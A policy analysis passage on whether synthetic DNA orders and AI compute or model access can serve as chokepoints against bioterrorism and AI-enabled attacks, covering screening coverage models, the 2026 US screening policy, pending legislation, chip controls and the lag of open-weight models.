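A provider can first stop an order when the customer opens an account. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, American and British guidance both tell providers to verify every customer's identity, and tell customers to declare any sequence of concern in the order and explain their legitimate use for it in advance. An attacker won't volunteer this information, but the provider can check whether the customer's name and employer are real.

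Next, software compares the order with databases of DNA from regulated pathogens. The US government's 2024 rules had providers examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the DNA code) and let them choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). An order with no matches can go into production.

Legitimate research often requires DNA from dangerous pathogens, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out, so a provider can't simply refuse every order that screening flags. Staff have to judge the customer by looking at their institution and publications and checking sanctions lists. Under the British guidance, they should also ask customers ordering sequences from some organisms for proof that they may legally obtain them. Staff can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the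 authorities.

British guidance asks DNA synthesis providers to keep customer information and to have customers update it every 18 months. Without records, investigators would struggle to trace a misused piece of DNA to the company that made it.

In most of the world, providers can skip screening. An international standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, specifies how to screen orders, but countries don't have to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. The scrutiny an order gets can therefore depend more on the provider and the country than on what the order contains. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* attributes this problem to the lack of a binding global standard.

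### The case for guarding DNA orders

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest argument for treating synthetic DNA as a chokepoint. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, wrote it for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Sentinel and its research partners spent several months comparing more than 200 points at which defenders could intervene against a biological attack, from pipettes to the safety cabinets in which biologists handle microbes, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising.

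Those who consider commercial DNA synthesis a chokepoint give three reasons for focusing on it rather than on other supplies. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, whereas many other supplies matter only for a narrow class of pathogens, so an attacker who couldn't get them could switch to a different pathogen. A DNA order also reveals far more about intent than an order for pipettes does, because the sequence can show whether the customer wants part of smallpox or a harmless fluorescent protein. Finally, gene-length DNA is hard to make well, and nobody can easily replicate commercial gene synthesis at home. By contrast, hobbyists already make their own standard broth for growing bacteria, so restricting it would achieve little.

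The claim that attackers can hardly avoid synthetic DNA is about engineered pandemics, not past attacks. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Aum Shinrikyo worked with agents that occur in nature, and if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender already had access to the bacterium at work, so screening DNA orders would have stopped neither. The case for screening therefore depends on a prediction about which attacks AI will make easier. Acting on that prediction is reasonable, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than mailed anthrax. Sentinel funds the development of screening tools, so it has some stake in whether DNA synthesis is seen as a chokepoint.

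Tests have shown that screening of DNA orders is incomplete, and some routes to a dangerous pathogen do not require a commercial order. DNA orders, unlike bomb material, therefore only partly meet the first half of the definition of a chokepoint.

Leading providers have screened voluntarily for more than a decade through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China. Many others have not joined them, mostly for economic reasons, according to IFP. Screening benefits the public but adds a small cost for the provider, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. A provider that ships dangerous DNA also loses nothing unless somebody traces the DNA back to it.

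### How many companies sell DNA?

IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide. A quarter are in the United States, a third in China and 11% in the European Union, about 70% in total.

*India’s DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) counts more than 700 companies worldwide that sell, resell or distribute custom DNA, many of which don't make it themselves. The count uses data from a global map published in 2025 by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that also develops a free screening tool. Of 59 Indian companies, 31 make custom DNA in India and 21 are third-party vendors, often of products from large American firms. Those 31 are about 9% of the world's manufacturers of custom DNA, which implies a total of about 340.

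| Location | Makers of custom DNA of any length (IBBIS map) | Makers of gene-length DNA (IFP, from its percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 111 | about 50 |
| China | 77 | about 66 |
| India | 31 | not given |
| European Union | not given | about 22 |
| World | about 340 | about 200 |

The two counts are compatible if the remaining difference comes from companies that make only short pieces. Fewer than half of American makers would then sell gene-length DNA, compared with more than four-fifths of Chinese ones. The counts still don't match perfectly, because IFP also writes that up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA. That could mean 1,000 companies, about three times IBBIS's total for makers of any kind. Nobody seems to have an exact census. A government would probably need to watch closer to 700 sellers than 200, because resellers also take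 orders.

These numbers are in the same range as the several hundred facilities that hold large quantities of nuclear material, so the number of providers does not by itself rule out effective control. But nuclear facilities are secured by keeping material inside, while DNA providers make money by shipping their products to people they don't know. Controlling the companies with the largest market shares would also give less protection than their size suggests, because an attacker needs only one willing seller, however small.

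### What partial coverage can achieve

That last point suggests screening is only as strong as its weakest provider. IFP disagrees, and its targets for 2030 reflect this. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers unsure which companies screen ("strategic ambiguity") and to keep DNA cheap and easy to buy for everyone else.

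The targets draw on a model that Sentinel built with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing biological misuse for over 25 years. It follows one attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability:

1. Fear of being caught, or the police, may stop the attacker before any order.
2. The attacker chooses a provider. The order succeeds if the attacker has identified a provider that doesn't screen, if a randomly chosen provider happens not to screen, or if the provider screens but misses the danger.
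3. A provider that catches the order may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who has failed, but whom neither the police nor discouragement has stopped, can try again.

IFP found that raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% changes almost nothing, because a determined attacker can still find a company that doesn't screen. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP says 75% would be much better than 30%, so the 80% target is not a threshold.

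A simplified version shows where these results come from. Let c be coverage and e effectiveness, here the chance that a provider that screens catches a dangerous order. (IFP's own target is worded slightly differently, as the share of providers that pass a test.) If an attacker picks a provider at random, the chance of being stopped is

c · e = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

so 72% of such orders fail and 28% get through. Some of those who fail will try again. If s is the share who do so after each refusal, a second round adds s × 0.72 × 0.28 to the successes, a third adds a smaller amount, and the total comes to

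(1 − c · e) / (1 − s · c · e).

About 44% of attackers eventually succeed if half of those stopped try again, and about 30% do if only a tenth try again. The table gives results from the same formula for other levels of coverage, with effectiveness still at 90%.

| Coverage | A tenth try again | Half try again | Nine-tenths try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% succeed | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 58% | 71% | 92% |
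| 80% | 30% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 11% | 18% | 53% |

Each additional provider that screens helps about as much as the last if attackers mostly give up after one refusal. Against persistent attackers, low coverage is nearly useless and most of the gain comes as coverage approaches 100%, which is the pattern IFP found. How often attackers try again matters about as much as how many companies screen. At 80% coverage, cutting the share of attackers who try again from 90% to 10% lowers the success rate from 80% to 30%.

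The example leaves out attackers who are deterred beforehand, which would lower the success rate, and attackers who know which providers screen, which would raise it. Nobody has data on the share of attackers in either group. In the case where half of those stopped try again, the success rate is 44%. If half of all would-be attackers never place an order because they fear arrest, it falls to 22%. If instead nobody is deterred, but a quarter of attackers know of a provider that doesn't screen, it rises to 58%.

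IFP's evidence for deterrence comes from car theft. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, and the signal sometimes led police to an entire criminal operation.

The comparison with LoJack is encouraging in one way, because a buyer of dangerous DNA would face a 72% chance of being stopped on a single order, while a car thief would have only a 2% chance of taking a car with a transmitter. But a professional thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once and may not care much about prison afterward. LoJack also led police to the thief, so the analogy holds only where providers report the orders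 they refuse and police follow up. And car owners had no reason to reveal that they had a transmitter, while a provider that screens orders may want to advertise it.

A leak rate of 28% is high for a failure this serious, judged against the benchmark domains. Counterfeit US notes have reached circulation at a higher rate, but a forged $20 bill costs someone only $20. The leak rate of nuclear custody is unknown, though few failures are known. Under the example's assumptions, four or five out of ten people who tried to buy dangerous DNA would eventually get it. Letting through only 1% of single orders would require coverage and effectiveness of at least 99% each.

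IFP describes the risk that remains at 80% or 90% coverage as small, which fits these numbers only if fear or the police stop most attackers. But an attacker who has the DNA still has much to do before having a weapon, and nearly all the novices in the Active Site trial failed its core tasks. A filter that stops half or two-thirds of attackers could therefore still be valuable in combination with others, which is how IFP wants to use it.

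### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It replaces the 2024 framework, under which providers only had to attest that they screened. President Trump had ordered a replacement in May 2025, and it came 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

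Under the policy, people and organizations that receive federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified companies called Adherent Suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

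Two features address weaknesses that the worked example exposes. First, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, will test screening software and suppliers by posing as an adversary, so that assessments of their effectiveness no longer depend on a company's word. NIST will also write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. Second, screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. If the FBI acts on these reports, fewer attackers will be free to try a second provider.

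The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no provider sees an order. The 2024 framework covered their sale. The new policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorized, and it allows only limited offline use, under conditions that NIST has verified.

Grantees that violate the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it.

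The policy applies only to federally funded buyers, so private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires it, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy's benefit depends largely on suppliers also screening customers it doesn't cover.

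Certification may also reduce strategic ambiguity about which suppliers screen. Grantees must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and presumably anyone else can too. For this reason, IFP warns against public lists of companies that screen. A rule that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict, because an attacker would then have to assume that any company in the country might screen.

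### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. It would apply to every company that makes DNA and sells it to people in the United States, as well as to makers and sellers of synthesis machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Companies would face audits and surprise tests, and those that failed would have a grace period before they lost their certification. The bill would also create a shared system for providers to compare suspicious orders while protecting customers' privacy. To limit the burden, it would let providers offer a faster review to universities with a good record.

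Damages under the bill could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. As introduced, the bill names resellers of machines but not resellers of DNA, although IBBIS's count suggests that resellers and distributors are a large part of the trade.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has sponsors from both parties. It dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, has reached the Senate, but it would only have NIST develop better standards and tests and wouldn't require companies to use them, according to Modern Action. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. NTI wants the sponsors to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress.

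Industry opposition, the usual obstacle to such laws, is largely absent. Large American providers have endorsed rules for the entire market because they already pay for screening and some competitors don't. In June 2026, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening. Its signatories include scientists, technologists and former White House officials, among them the chemistry Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

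The European Union may end up with the strictest rules. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national rules on screening differ or don't exist. The act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with audits by the member states and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). For any company with more than $15 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be higher than under S. 3741. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, goes further in its opinion on the act and recommends licensing the end users of products of concern, with procedures like those for the ingredients of illegal drugs (EESC, 2026).

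According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), DNA synthesis screening is a small part of a proposed EU law meant mainly to simplify regulation and make European biotechnology more competitive. Progress has been slow. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that on 16 June 2026 health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the law itself. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027.

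Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024, and its government has named mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that a British mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, for a net benefit of £150 million a year. That implies costs of around £60 million a year. The benefits come from averted pandemics, so the ratio is no more reliable than the guess about how likely an engineered pandemic is.

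New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but by March 2026 it had stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins. However, large Chinese providers such as BGI and Tsingke belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. India also has no national screening policy, and no Indian company had joined the IGSC when Namdeo and Ameneiros wrote.

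China's position matters most for IFP's 80% target. If every gene-length provider in the United States and the EU screened, coverage would be only about 36%, and reaching 80% would require more than two-thirds of the companies everywhere else to screen too. If every Chinese provider also screened, coverage would rise to about 69%, and a little over a third of the remaining companies would be enough to meet the target. The target is therefore out of reach without most Chinese providers, whether they screen because of a Chinese law, by choice or because their customers demand it.

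Mehta and Hopkins think that demand from American customers could do much to improve screening abroad. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so foreign companies have a strong reason to meet American rules, and they think domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. IFP knows of at least one German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants. This pressure should work well on large exporters, but it won't affect companies that sell only in their own countries or have no interest in American customers, and those companies are likely to have the weakest screening.

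### Objections to relying on DNA orders

Several biologists who support screening have criticized the American policy. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (“US issues new rules on synthetic DNA”), summarizes their comments to the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy as a start that will make DNA harder to misuse, but he objects that some key terms are vague and that it covers only federally funded researchers. He also expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. He hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get the DNA.

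NIST still has to write the detailed standards and could use them to define the vague terms, and S. 3741 would close the funding gap. But NIST's duties under the policy are subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but he worries that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If it doesn't, suppliers could go back to vouching for their own screening.

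Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University questions how much screening can achieve even if everyone complies. The policy applies only in the United States and leaves open other ways of making a dangerous pathogen. Its rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more resources into vaccines, hospital readiness and other measures that also help against natural pandemics.

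The market-access argument partly answers her first point. She is plainly right about the machines, though the problem is still manageable. IFP says that few are in use so far, and that building controls into new machines is far easier than adding them to thousands of old ones later, but it also says that nobody works full-time on securing them. On vaccines and hospitals, IFP agrees that countermeasures are the long-term answer and presents screening as a way to delay attacks until they are ready. The two sides mainly disagree about how long screening can do this, which depends on how long attackers will still need a provider.

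Sentinel itself has become more cautious about this. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad, Janika Schmitt and Tessa Alexanian (2026) called the policy a big step toward their targets the day after the White House issued it. They also wrote that, because of technical advances over the previous six months, screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself, and that more capable AI agents may require changes to many current screening procedures. Sentinel is working on broader screening and has started a second program to guard other points, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and stocks of live pathogens. It says it would give screening lower priority if screening became much less robust.

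DNA synthesis is becoming easier to do without a commercial provider, and nuclear custodians have not had to plan for anything similar. IFP expects benchtop machines to make longer sequences and spread to more laboratories. Each machine without built-in screening is another place where someone could make DNA that no provider has checked.

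## Can control of computing power and model access be a chokepoint?

Screening can stop a dangerous DNA order, but it doesn't restrict the AI model that helped the customer decide what to order, and it doesn't apply to cyberattacks. Keeping capable models away from attackers would help in both domains. Governments can try to do this through compute controls, which are rules on who may buy, hold or use the advanced chips that companies need to train and run AI. Developers can also decide who may use their finished models. Either approach could be a chokepoint for as long as attackers need something that only a few companies have.

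### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name four properties that make chips easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. First, training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips working together in a data center that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect large projects. Second, chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. Third, officials can count chips and calculate how much computing power they provide. Fourth, very few companies can make them. Some steps in the supply chain have a single supplier, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

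In the comparison with uranium, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data center to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. Governments could then borrow from nuclear safeguards by giving chips serial numbers, keeping a register of owners and inspecting the sites. Outsiders can already measure large facilities, even in countries that don't volunteer the information. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

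Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar case in 2025, with terrorists in mind. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes their plan as having three parts: governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the parameters of models that could do great harm, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help an attacker.

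### Where the comparison breaks down

Stolen uranium has to be physically moved, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with a copy can easily duplicate. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limit of their own analogy with uranium. Bomb designs have leaked without much effect because whoever had them still needed the material. Published model parameters are more like the material, since they let a person with moderate expertise skip the training and the chips it required. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

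Chips also have many legitimate uses, while highly enriched uranium has few outside weapons. The memory that manufacturers will have shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, here built on a leading model) at once, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A thousand agents attacking networks around the clock would use between 6 and 30 parts per million of that capacity. The 20 kg of bomb material in the documented seizures is a similar share of the world's stock. But stolen uranium is missing from a store, whereas the agents could run on chips that are where they should be, rented by a customer who looks like any other, so counting chips would not reveal them. Monitoring what the chips are doing would help, but it could expose trade secrets and private data.

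Smugglers also get chips past export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang said the company had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek. The think tank's estimate spans more than a factor of ten, which is a bad sign for hopes of controlling chips like plutonium. The United States can trace all but about 2% of the plutonium it produced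 or acquired.

Controls on chips can slow a government or company that wants to compete with the leading developers even if some chips get through, because it needs hundreds of thousands of them. A small group needs only a few, or none if it rents them. Compute controls are therefore least effective against small groups, which are the main concern in bioterrorism and ordinary cybercrime. Nuclear custody, by contrast, stops small groups but not governments.

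### The falling price of a given ability

Even a perfect register of chips would lose much of its value if attackers needed fewer of them each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. A task that costs $1,000 to run today would then cost

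$1,000 / 13 ≈ $77 after one year, and $1,000 / 13² ≈ $6 after two.

The cost falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily, the same task would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. The fast early drop is a problem for compute controls, because a dangerous ability is most worth guarding while it is new.

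These figures are prices, but the effect of compute controls depends on how many chips the task needs. That number probably falls more slowly than the price. Companies may charge a premium for a new ability and drop the premium when competitors arrive, as Roodman and Bye suggest, or they may sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. At that rate, the $1,000 task would still cost only $10 to $40 after two years. The simulated break-in that GPT-6.2 Astra completed for about $50 in computing would cost about $4 a year later at the 13-fold rate, and a hundred attempts would cost less than $400.

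Training is a separate expense. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break it into two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) computing operations, and the training method f_a turns those operations into a model with performance p, so

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better methods halved the operations needed for a fixed score in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If the same trends held for a language model that cost $100 million to train, matching its performance would cost $28 million after one year and $8 million after two.

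Language models may not follow the trend for image recognition. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much faster rate. A commenter used some of the same data and got 16- to 26-fold per year. At 16-fold, matching the $100 million model after two years would cost about $400,000. Training costs are therefore much more uncertain than running costs.

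Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance each year. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance for the same money, including the company that spent $100 million in the first place. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at the few companies that spend the most, and spread later. The leaders keep their advantage unless performance has a ceiling, beyond which a better model makes no practical difference. An attacker may well meet such a ceiling, because someone who wants to break into a poorly defended clinic gains nothing from a model that could also break into a bank.

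Toner draws the same line for policy. Compute controls can work against a frontier target, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, because those always need huge numbers of chips. They work poorly against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which gets cheaper every year once someone has achieved it. She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller and smaller share of them.

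### How long do open-weight models take to catch up?

An attacker doesn't have to wait until training gets cheap, because some developers pay for the training themselves and then publish the result. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months:

- On general ability, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one was 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*
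- On its own index of general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.
- On cyber tasks, two leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
- A later open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
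- Open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

The lag may not keep shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the performance gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. Developers may also have private models that are better than anything they sell, which would make the true lag longer than these comparisons show.

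A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3, which succeeded GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model. Such a gap is to be expected, because closed models went from never solving AISI's hardest network simulation to solving it every time in a single generation. Being one generation behind matters a lot, but only until the next open-weight release. If the cyber lag stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model that solves the simulation every time by about the middle of 2027.

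Once that happens, the developer cannot refuse requests, close accounts or recall the model. A user can run it on private or rented hardware, where nobody checks the requests. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes from this that the nuclear model of verification is no longer enough for AI and weapons of mass destruction. The organization has worked on nuclear treaties for decades and has no obvious reason to understate what safeguards can do.

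### Biology models that need few chips

Besides chatbots, biology researchers use specialized AI models, trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, for work such as predicting a protein's shape. Many of these models need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. According to Sastry and colleagues, one of the main limits of compute controls is that narrow models can have dangerous abilities yet need little computing power.

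President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was an attempt to allow for this. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³, a thousand times lower. A high-end chip of that period can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, reaching the general threshold in a month would take about 100,000 chips, too many to hide, while reaching the biological one would take about 100.

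A hundred chips would fit in a few server racks, and a university or small company could rent them. They would also be hard to track among all the chips sold. Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equivalent to about two million of those high-end chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If 1% of that quarter's shipments went missing, they would be enough for 200 such projects at once. Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls to protect privacy and ordinary research. This is sensible, but it would leave many biology models outside the controls.

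How much this gap matters depends on who would use the models. Using a specialized model requires knowing what to ask and what to do with the answer, so such models probably add little for the novices in the Active Site trial and more for trained scientists. Restricting training data or access to the finished models would affect those scientists more directly than counting chips.

### Restricting access to finished models

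A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can check who its customers are, refuse some requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. When only two or three companies have an ability, controlling access to their models comes closer to a chokepoint than controlling chips does, because anyone who wants the ability has to go through those companies or steal from them.

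Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited group of defenders instead of the public, under a program called Project Glasswing. This was meant to let the defenders look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

The US government can also force a closed model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A government cannot do the same to an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, especially when the developer is Chinese. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught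 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it.

Raschka's timeline gives an idea of how long a restriction can matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached its score on his index in about the second week of June 2026. Less than five months later, by 4 November at the latest, anyone could download a model with a higher score. The government kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, about an eighth of that period.

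*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) treats advances in open-weight models as settling the question. It was written in the week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. He is right about the long run, but "moot" overstates the case. In July the British and American institutes still found a significant gap on cyber, and a delay of a few months is useful if defenders know which abilities are coming and use the time to prepare.

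### What the delay is worth

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a leading model shows a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for biological materials and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts that let defenders start sooner. She objects to trying to keep a given ability out of circulation forever, which she thinks would fail and would require increasingly intrusive policing.

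The weak point is how long defenses take. Suppose that defenders get w months of warning before a model's release, that open-weight models catch up ℓ months after it, and that a defense takes d months to put in place. Attackers then have the ability without the defense for

d − (w + ℓ) months.

The new American policy on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after President Trump's order, so d is 29 even though the policy covers only federally funded buyers. With one month of warning and a four-month lag, attackers would be ahead for two years. Governments can shorten that period by starting before anyone has demonstrated the ability, and in biology they have had years of warning. But a delay of a few months doesn't help much if the response takes more than two years.

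Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the repairs too hard, and that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived together. Sastry and colleagues are much more favorable to compute controls but reach a fairly similar conclusion. They suggest that such controls may affect when an ability spreads and to whom, more than whether it spreads, and that society will have to use the time to prepare.

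### Controlling AI or defending its targets

If controls only delay attackers, governments might do better to put most of their effort into protecting the targets. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI gets less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* for speeding up technologies that favor defense, partly because he distrusted any plan that concentrates control of AI in a few hands.

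In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so a ban on dangerous abilities would constantly erode and delay their spread by a few months at most. To enforce the ban, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers may publish. Relying on a single chokepoint is also brittle, they argue, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be worse if the country had neglected other defenses.

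Critics of access controls find their best evidence in software. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had better access to the systems being tested than attackers did, so the tools ended up strengthening software. The US government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s but failed, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

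Chips are a physical bottleneck for training the most advanced AI models. Their supply chain depends on a single company at some steps, which makes it narrower than anything in the nuclear trade. But there is no physical bottleneck for running a model that somebody has already published, which is what most attackers would do.

One weakness of the software precedent is that automated tools largely helped defenders who had skilled staff. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this, accepting that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. One reply in The Next Web's article is that attackers adapt faster than hospitals can. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires, such as passing laws, funding programs and coordinating agencies. Restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a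 president can impose them alone.

In biology, defending downstream largely means guarding other chokepoints. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, but these controls are imperfect too. Since neither they nor limits on computing power and model access will stop every attacker, having both is safer than having one, provided an attacker has to get past both.

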